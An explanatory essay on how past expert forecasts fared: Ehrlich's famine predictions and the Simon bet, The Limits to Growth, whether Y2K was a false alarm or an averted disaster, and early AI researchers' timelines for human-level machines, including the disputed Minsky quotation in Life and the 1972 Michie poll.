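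Even if famine records were poor, that many deaths would have shown up in the overall death rate. Two hundred million deaths in a decade is 20 million a year, which would have added four or five deaths per 1,000 people to the annual rate in a world of about four billion. Reason's obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, reports that the rate instead fell from 12 per 1,000 in 1968 to 8 in 2023. A death rate depends partly on how young the population is, but life expectancy does not, and it rose from 57 years to 73.

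Hunger also became less common, although Reason's obituary makes the improvement look larger than it was. It compares the 37 percent of people in developing countries who were undernourished around 1970 with 8.2 percent in 2024, a figure for the whole world, including rich countries. UNICEF UK's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) reports that the latest world estimate is 7.8 percent for 2025. That is about 645 million people, and a United Nations briefing gave a range of 608 to 696 million.

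### The Green Revolution

Much of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice that farmers grew with more fertiliser and irrigation. Ehrlich counted the new varieties among the "hopeful signs" of 1968, but thought it too early to judge their potential. Within three years India's grain harvest had grown from about 95 million tonnes to about 108 million. Worldwide, food supply per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s, while the population has more than doubled.

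Nobody can say exactly how many people would have starved without the new crops. Ehrlich's forecast would be easier to defend if he had predicted famine unless there was such a breakthrough, but he wrote that no crash programme would be enough to prevent it.

He also thought of famine mainly as a matter of whether harvests could keep up with population. The World Peace Foundation's catalogue lists four main triggers of famine: bad weather, government policy, war and genocide. Population growth isn't one of them, though it can leave a country more exposed to any of them. A forecast based only on harvests and birth rates therefore misses much of what turns hunger into mass death, such as the government policy that largely caused the Chinese famine of 1959–61.

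### Did Ehrlich speak for the experts?

Ehrlich's own writing gives some support to the claim that "experts" predicted the famines. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever", and he quoted two specialists who agreed with him about India.

Raymond Ewell did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, though he thought it might manage by 1990 or 2000. The economist Louis Bean studied 18 years of Indian harvests and concluded that production had reached its maximum, at 93 to 95 million tons. He gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

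Ewell and Bean were both too pessimistic, but much more careful than Ehrlich. Ewell thought India needed more time, and Bean gave a range, a period and odds, so anyone could check his forecast against the harvests. Neither man predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in the passages Ehrlich quoted.

Ehrlich also mentioned people who disagreed. He wrote that some agriculturists, especially in the US Department of Agriculture, had moved from pessimism to "limited optimism" after the good harvests of 1967. He mocked "professional optimists" who announced the end of the population explosion whenever birth rates dipped. The demographer Donald Bogue had published an article called "The End of the Population Explosion" the year before Ehrlich's book came out.

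Others were as gloomy as Ehrlich. William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, put their forecast in the title of their book, *Famine—1975!* The demographer Kingsley Davis, whom Ehrlich quoted at length, argued that voluntary family planning could not control population growth because it left couples free to have as many children as they wanted. Many specialists in the late 1960s worried about food, but Ehrlich was far more certain about the death toll than the evidence he quoted from them justified.

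### India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy

The most serious charge against Ehrlich is that his book led governments to force people to have fewer children. The journalist Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the mass starvation "never came to pass, but the policies he advocated for did". She notes that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation.

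Ehrlich supported coercion. An Indian official, S. Chandrasekhar, had proposed sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent doctors, helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Demsas describes the proposal as a plan to sterilise every man "who he [Ehrlich] decided had had enough children", but Chandrasekhar set the three-child threshold.

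Compulsory sterilisation was under discussion in India before *The Population Bomb* came out. The country had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and President Johnson was already using food aid to press India on family planning in the mid-1960s. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly traces the later abuses to a large network of foundations, aid agencies, foreign governments and Indian officials.

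In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh attributes much of the scientific case for China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European population models on a trip abroad in 1978. Those models drew more on *The Limits to Growth* than on Ehrlich, and the Chinese government had already been campaigning for smaller families for most of the 1970s.

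In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, Dorling (2026) makes the weaker claim that Ehrlich's emphasis on population "influenced oppressive policies". This is plausible because the book sold millions of copies, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that he caused those policies. Ehrlich is responsible for what he recommended, whether or not anyone followed his advice.

One of Ehrlich's recommendations could have been disastrous. The Paddocks wanted the United States to sort hungry countries the way army medics sort the wounded, and to send food only to those it could save. They thought India was probably beyond saving. Ehrlich wrote that there was "no rational choice" but to adopt some form of this plan. In 1966 the United States had sent India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. Ending those shipments because famine seemed inevitable might have caused a famine.

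### The bet with Julian Simon

In 1980 Ehrlich made a forecast that was much easier to score. The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and the two bet on it. Ehrlich's side chose a $1,000 basket of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten). If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. The bet had clear *resolution criteria*, rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction is right or wrong.

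The population kept growing, but the metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket's price had fallen to about $424 in 1980 dollars.

Simon won fairly, but he was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, and they vary a lot from decade to decade. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

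So the bet is weak evidence about whether resources become scarcer as population grows. It has almost no bearing on the famine forecast, which had already failed when the two men agreed on their terms.

### What *The Limits to Growth* modelled

Critics often pair *The Population Bomb* with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. *The Limits to Growth* does not forecast an economic collapse by 2000, though people often say it does, and Reason describes it as projecting "imminent economic collapse".

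Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens built a computer model of the world for *The Limits to Growth*. It had five main quantities, each of which affected the others: population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. More industry, for example, raised food production but also used up resources and caused pollution, which eventually reduced harvests.

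They then ran the model under different assumptions. In the standard run, people kept behaving as they had in the past. Industry grew until resources became so expensive to extract that little capital was left for anything else, and then output, food and finally population fell during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the resources, growth lasted longer before pollution ended it. When they assumed that the world stabilised its population and industry, the model held steady for a time, but resources still ran down and industrial output fell. It reached a lasting balance only when they added recycling, pollution control and similar policies.

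The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was that if the growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072.

The date of 2000 may come from a table in the book that shows how long known reserves of various minerals would last if consumption kept growing. It gives gold 9 years and oil 20. The next column repeats the calculation with five times the reserves, which gives gold 29 years and oil 50. Quoting only the first set of figures can make it seem that the authors expected oil to run out in 1992. Economists have a better criticism, which applies whatever date people attach to the model. They objected from the start that it made too little allowance for rising prices, which encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes.

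### Ehrlich's defence and the dispute after his death

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong about the main point. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the book's basic message was "even more important today" than forty years earlier. They admitted that their timing had been badly off and that the scenarios had been a tactical mistake, because critics treated them as failed predictions. They also thought the book had been too optimistic about the future.

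Their complaint about the scenarios is fair, but it doesn't apply to the prologue, which was a forecast. At 90 Ehrlich conceded a little more, saying he would give some things in the book "different emphasis", according to Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*. He added that a scientist who still believed exactly the same things after 50 years must be in a pretty dull field.

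Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and the obituaries differed on what he had predicted. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' notice, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), mentions only "dire consequences". Dorling writes that Ehrlich alerted the public to "possible problems", although Ehrlich had called the famines unavoidable. Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) is more balanced, covering both his honours and the criticism he received when his worst predictions failed. At the other extreme, *Reason* calls him "never right but never in doubt".

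The argument started again on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal, published a tribute to Ehrlich. On 1 December the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*. Demsas replied to the tribute on 3 December. According to her, it called Ehrlich a "visionary" and dealt with *The Population Bomb* in a single paragraph. She objected that it put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks, as if the failure were only his critics' opinion. She is right, because the famines he predicted did not kill hundreds of millions of people, and the world death rate went down.

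But her headline goes too far in the other direction, as does the line beneath it, where she asks how many billions of people someone has to "wish dead" before a eulogy mentions it. Ehrlich was prepared to cut off food aid, which is bad enough, but he wanted governments to lower birth rates because he thought the alternative was mass death. He also got some things right. In the same book he warned that lead from petrol was building up in people's bodies, and governments later banned leaded petrol for that reason.

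## Was Y2K a false alarm or an averted disaster?

Y2K was partly a false alarm and partly an averted disaster. The bug was a real fault that would probably have done serious damage to banks and other organisations with large, old computer systems if nobody had repaired it. But the forecasts of general collapse were wrong, and a good part of the money spent on preparations probably went on equipment that was never in danger. The comparison that some articles drew in 2026 between Y2K and the fear of AI can therefore support either taking that fear seriously or dismissing it.

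### The fault in the dates

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer storage was expensive, and a punched card held only 80 characters. Programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, and their programs treated every year as beginning with 19. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, the computer consultant de Jager (1997) illustrated the problem with his own age. He was born in 1955, so in 1996 a program correctly calculated his age as 96 − 55 = 41. In 2000, the same program would calculate 00 − 55 and get −55.

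The same mistake ruins interest calculations. Suppose someone borrowed $1,000 in 1995 at 5 percent simple interest. By 2000 they owe $250 in interest, but the program calculates

$$1000 \times 0.05 \times (00 - 95) = -4750$$

and credits the borrower with $4,750. Other programs made the error in the opposite direction. In January 2000 a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for one film, which is a hundred years' rental at $2.50 a day.

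Any programmer could correct a sum like this, but first they had to find it. De Jager pointed out that a company might have 100 million lines of code, and that someone reading one line per second during office hours would need 13 years to finish. Programmers had also labelled dates however they liked (he mentions one called "Snowball").

Once programmers found a date, they could expand the year to four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing. A windowed program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Such a program would work through 2019 but misread 2020 as 1920.

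People worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory machinery, because they were numerous and hard to inspect.

### What people predicted

The best-known early warning was de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000", which the trade paper *Computerworld* published in September 1993. He later told IT World Canada that the headline was not his and that the article was "rather boring", but the writing was lively. He compared the problem to a car crash, wrote that the industry was heading for something worse, and called what the industry had delivered "a catastrophe". But the harms he emphasised were a repair bill of billions of dollars and a loss of trust in computer professionals, not the end of civilisation.

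His 1997 article went much further. He asked readers to imagine a world with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. The passage begins "Unless they are fixed", so the forecast is conditional, and he wrote the article to persuade companies to make the repairs. The forecast was still exaggerated, because he applied it to every computer program in the world.

In the summer of 1997, the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 30 percent, and early in 1998 he raised it to 60 percent, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. He thought the recession could be as bad as the slump of 1973–74. By July 1998, American Banker was reporting his estimate as 70 percent.

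That same month the computer security researcher Ross Anderson gave colleagues at Cambridge University a much wider spread of outcomes, which he later published in Anderson (1999), *The Millennium Bug*. He gave a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, a 15 percent chance of lesser disruption, a 60 percent chance that business failures abroad would cause trouble indirectly, and a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a stove and a well, partly because of the bug. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he would bother to fix it.

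Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on Y2K, said in June 1998 that he did not know what would happen. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as saying it might be "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

Officials grew calmer as the date approached. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's Y2K council, told a conference that economists expected the bug to affect American output by only two or three tenths of a percent, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*. In November 1999 Edward Kelley, a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported that inspectors had given more than 99 percent of American banks a satisfactory rating. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of public confidence, as The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports.

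Some people prepared for much worse. Michigan Public's *Y2K seems like a joke now* describes Scott Olmstead, a Californian who bought a mobile home, a propane generator and a year's supply of dehydrated food, and was shopping for a handgun. He was a computer programmer, so technical knowledge did not always make people calmer. At the other extreme, the Australian economist John Quiggin published an article titled "Y2K bug may never bite" in September 1999.

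Experts therefore did not share one prediction about Y2K, and their forecasts answered two different questions. De Jager's 1997 article described what would happen without repairs, and since people made the repairs, a quiet January cannot refute it. Yardeni knew about the repairs and thought there might be too little time to finish them. In November 1999 a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Both were forecasts of what would actually happen, so the repairs do not excuse them. The travel warning was wrong, and Yardeni's recession did not arrive, although one miss does not prove that his 70 percent estimate was unreasonable.

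### What the repairs cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects several cost estimates. De Jager's figure is an earlier forecast.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
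| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| de Jager, in 1997 | World | More than $600 billion |

None of the worldwide figures for Y2K spending is reliable. Companies replaced many old machines that they would soon have replaced anyway, and the Commerce Department recognised that this accounted for some of the spending.

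Some of the money was wasted. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work, recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades, sometimes by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. At Cambridge, one department used the Y2K survey to ask for a new staffroom microwave.

### What went wrong before and after midnight

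The bug began causing trouble years before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her birth year as "88". Card terminals rejected cards that expired in "00". In the last week of 1999, machines that checked dates four working days ahead began refusing cards across Britain.

Engineers could also test systems by moving their clocks forward. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same kind of test in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. These tests are the best evidence that the danger was real, because they show what unrepaired systems did when the date changed.

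Other tests showed that forecasters had greatly overestimated the danger from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, testing had lowered the expected rate to 0.001 percent. Most such chips do not track the date. The New York Review of Books explained before the rollover that a car's computer usually counts miles or hours of running, not calendar years.

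Rare faults could still matter. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those 83 had a fault. Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

After midnight there were hundreds of failures, mostly small. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, arrived a day late. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware stopped working. Repairs caused some of the failures. One repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

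The senators listed many such incidents, but warned that they had not verified each one or established that the bug caused it. Some later accounts also exaggerate the incidents. Thomas includes "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the senators recorded only minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven American plants and problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones. The historian Zachary Loeb, writing in Newsday, much more cautiously mentions "problems" at more than a dozen nuclear plants.

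The worst documented harm happened in Britain, where a program at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages from 4 January 2000. The program used age to help estimate the risk that a baby had Down's syndrome, and about 150 women at high risk received results that put them at low risk. (The Independent first reported 154 in *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*.) Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

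The error lasted until 24 May. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but thought they were seeing a different mix of patients. Thomas credits a health visitor with spotting the problem, while The Independent reports that a routine audit found it.

### The case for a false alarm

On 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000) was already arguing, in *Rankin On Thursday*, against the charge that consultants had invented the bug to make money. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes a much better skeptical case. He accepts that the fault existed and that a few systems that had to run continuously needed repairs in advance. For everything else, he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break.

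Quiggin's main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored it. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries made few preparations. If the danger had been as great as governments believed, these places should have suffered badly in January 2000, but Quiggin found they had few or no problems.

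He also thinks people could have worked this out beforehand. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs were already handling the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implies about two failures in 2000 for every one the year before. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This was a good reason to expect less trouble, but it did not make doing nothing safe. Gartner's percentage was itself a guess, and the success of accounting programs was little evidence that power stations would keep working.

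Quiggin explains the overspending by managers' incentives, without assuming a conspiracy. A manager who recommended waiting might face blame, or a lawsuit, if anything broke, while one who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because he could credit the repairs if January was quiet. Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits also helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on the courts to settle blame.

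### The case for an averted disaster

Thomas gives examples of faults that engineers found in time. British staff discovered one that would have stopped the Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing. The US Coast Guard found others that would have made ships lose steering control. Koskinen testified that he knew of nobody working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. People who did the repairs are more reliable about the faults they found than about whether all the work was necessary.

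The senators concluded that the effort was justified, though they admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". They suggested that countries that started late had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and that multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations. They also pointed to some organisations that had wound their clocks back, switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

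Late starters also used tools and fixes that others had paid for. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998. According to Thomas, it instead fell to a few pennies because programmers had built software that found and corrected dates automatically. Manufacturers also distributed corrected software worldwide, and an article in The Conversation argues that this protected people who had not prepared.

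Quiggin accepts that a very poor country with few computers might be less vulnerable, but calls the idea absurd for Italy. He argues that countries with older machines should, if anything, have suffered more. He also doubts that borrowed fixes could have helped much if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that someone had to check individually, and he asks why, if borrowing did work, Australia didn't do the same.

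He is right about Italy and about the devices. The last question is a good one for Australia, but it does not show that everyone could have waited. Somebody had to write the tools and pay for the corrected software before Italy could use them.

Italy also did more than the story suggests. Thomas cites figures for 1999 that put Italian spending at $97 per telephone line, about half the American figure of $195. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how much a country relied on digital systems. But the comparison covers only one year, and most of the American work came earlier: the same research firm estimated that the United States spent $34 billion in 1999 and $134 billion in all. If Italy did most of its work at the end, the gap in total spending per line was much wider than two to one.

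The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen agreed that many people had made ad hoc repairs at the end and got through well. He insisted only that organisations with very large systems could not have done so. Quiggin wanted a vigorous effort on critical systems. They mainly disagree about the systems in between.

The Sheffield case counts against Quiggin's rule. The screening program did not have to run continuously, so it would have been a candidate for fix on failure. But that approach works only if someone notices the failure, and nobody in Sheffield noticed it for more than four months.

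### What data would settle it

The argument is about what would have happened if nobody had fixed the bug. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of systems from before the repairs, with a record of what each one did when its clock passed midnight, how much harm followed and how long it took to fix. They would also have to compare similar organisations that did and did not make repairs, and find out which of the unprepared ones had received corrected software from a supplier, perhaps without realising it.

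Nobody collected such data on a large scale. Quiggin complained in 2005 that no government had done a serious evaluation, and twenty-five years after the event he wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Companies had no reason to publicise their failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre even though reliable news services had reported some. The senators' list includes faults at more than 15 percent of French small businesses, so the absence of complaints from small firms may be partly due to firms not reporting their faults, though a national power cut could not have gone unnoticed.

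The closest thing to a proper study is Anderson's account of Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Their staff treated patients, ran particle accelerators and flew aircraft. In 1998 the university asked each of them to list its systems and check them. Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their date reset. Some needed a software patch from the supplier, and a few had to be replaced, including several radiation counters and two door-entry systems. Anderson judged that none of the replaced systems would have caused a catastrophe if staff had ignored it until January 2000. For instance, they could have replaced a failed electronic lock with a metal one within half an hour. He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off had it done nothing.

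This strongly supports Quiggin on small and medium-sized organisations. But Anderson was judging what would have happened if Cambridge alone had done nothing. Manufacturers had already written patches for the university's most expensive equipment, and he acknowledged that Cambridge still depended on outside supplies such as electricity. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what would have happened if manufacturers, banks and power companies had also done nothing. The experience of Italian firms and American schools has the same limitation.

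### The preparedness paradox

The *preparedness paradox* is that successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been real. Speaking from experience, Koskinen remarked in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been for half the world to stop and for someone then to restart it. In Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, the software engineer Robert Glass complained that critics had put programmers in a "Catch-22" because they would have taken the blame for a disaster, but people accused them of wasting money after they prevented one.

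The paradox is a good reply to anyone who argues that nothing happened, so there was never any danger, but it is not evidence that the danger was real. One would expect a quiet night whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary. Koskinen overlooked this when he argued, in *What Happened to Y2K?*, that the smooth date change showed the work had succeeded.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a danger is real or imaginary, and that repairs have a 90 percent chance of working if it is real. If the danger is imaginary, calm is certain. After a calm night, the probability that it was real is

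$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

so the calm has barely changed their mind. Now suppose they look only at a place that made no repairs, where a real danger would have left a 20 percent chance of calm. If that place is calm too, the same sum gives 17 percent, which is a big drop. But if fixes made elsewhere had raised its chance of calm to 70 percent, the answer is 41 percent. This is why so much of the argument over Y2K turns on whether Italy and the small firms were really unprotected.

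Anyone who invokes the paradox therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that little went wrong. For Y2K, the clock tests and the faults that engineers corrected provide that evidence for large business systems and some industrial ones. There is no such evidence for fax machines and microwave ovens, most of which were never going to fail. The tests don't come close to supporting Glass's guess that 99 percent of the money was well spent.

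## Did the first AI researchers promise human-level machines within a generation?

Several of them did, in their own words and with dates, and those dates passed without human-level machines. Their forecasts are easier to score than the ones about Y2K because nobody was trying to prevent what they predicted. But people who retell this history often include a magazine quotation that its supposed speaker denied, and leave out the researchers who expected the work to take much longer.

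In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources and read them in context. He did this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how much to discount current forecasts because earlier ones had failed. He found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated some of that hype.

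### The Dartmouth summer

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, organised by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester. In their 1955 proposal, they started from the conjecture that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence, but gave no date for this. They expected "a significant advance" that summer on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language. People sometimes say that they promised to solve the whole problem in one summer, which overstates what they proposed.

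That was still a lot to expect from ten people in two months. In 2006 McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought", so he may have hoped for more than he put in writing.

### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, made several forecasts in a talk in 1957. The most ambitious was that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he set no date for this. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would write music that critics valued. The chess forecast fell due in 1967, but a computer did not beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

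Simon's best-known line comes from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the job in which they are relatively most productive. Suppose a machine can keep accounts at a hundredth of what a clerk costs, and drive a bulldozer at half of what a driver costs. The machine is cheaper at both jobs, but a firm with only a few machines should use them for the accounts and leave the bulldozers to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs of this kind, including some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

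Muehlhauser thinks this passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level machines. That seems too generous. People would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines outdid them at everything, so the principle of comparative advantage doesn't limit what machines can do. Simon also separated his technological claim from his economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His technological forecast was for 1980, and it was wrong. The passage does show that he wasn't predicting the end of human work.

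### Good's moving date

The mathematician I. J. Good stated his forecasts with unusual care. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The estimate assumed that such a machine would be built within a century, which he called "odds on". He thought the machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" of progress would follow.

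In 1962 I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1978 and estimated its cost at $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 his estimate for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years. Although he gave ranges and odds, his forecasts were much too optimistic.

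### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Because he wrote "may", the statement is hard to score as right or wrong.

Minsky made a definite forecast in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by the 1990s, and it did not. Of all the famous statements, this one best fits the charge of promising too much, and Minsky undoubtedly wrote it.

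The statement people quote most is much more extreme. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

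Darrach was an unreliable reporter. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it looked into one room after another, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the project, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Two histories of the field report that Minsky denied the statement and wrote a rebuttal.

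The denials have weaknesses too. Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal. Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997, long after the forecast had become an embarrassment. In the same interview, he said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. McCarthy told a colleague in April 1972 that such a system might take five years or five hundred, but this does not establish what Minsky thought in 1970.

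In Darrach's favour, he wrote that he had checked Minsky's timetable with other researchers, and that many found it wishful and said they would need 15 years. If he invented the quotation, he must also have invented or misdescribed those conversations. But only three years earlier, Minsky had published a forecast that allowed a whole generation. It is more likely than not that Darrach distorted what Minsky said, but nobody can now prove it.

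The quotation should therefore come with both the reporter's name and the denial. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, records it as a forecast Minsky himself made in 1970 that was wrong by 1978. AIWS's *This week in The History of AI* is more careful in saying that *Life* "quoted" Minsky, but it calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Even Muehlhauser, who went back to the magazine, writes that the machine would be "able to" educate itself, where Darrach wrote that it would "begin to".

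### What the field thought in 1972

The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to," machine intelligence, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The poll included a question about how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human.

| Years until human-level machine intelligence | Answers | Share |
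|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The poll had 67 participants, but four evidently skipped this question. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives the full 67, while the same research group's *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives 63, which matches the number of individual answers to this question listed in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*.

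In all, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years. Muehlhauser describes the next 32 percent as expecting them in 20 to 50 years, and gives the last group as 42 percent, though 26 out of 63 is 41 percent. The middle group is hard to interpret because there was no option between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that some people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

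The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared, only two had a median further in the future, and the other ten all date from 2005 or later. People disagree about what counts as human-level, so it's still arguable whether 2022 was too early, but it was a much better guess than 1978 or 1980. Only one person in 63 chose ten years or less, so if Minsky did say "three to eight years", almost nobody in the poll agreed with him.

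Michie explained very little about how the poll's participants were chosen, and some of them worked only in related fields. These people may have been less optimistic than researchers at the leading AI laboratories. But 63 answers to one question are better evidence of general opinion than a few memorable sentences from three or four people.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

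### The doubters

Some prominent people had disagreed with the optimists from early on. Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, told a panel in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components shared each task. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

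John Pierce, the research director at Bell Labs, spoke at the same 1961 event and admitted that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky said he would bet on what an IBM computer could eventually learn to read, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work closely together before machines could do much on their own. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves until 1980. He wrote that this left about 15 years for the partnership, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

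Most early AI papers contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. If so, a collection of published forecasts will make the field look more optimistic than it was, even if every forecast is quoted accurately.

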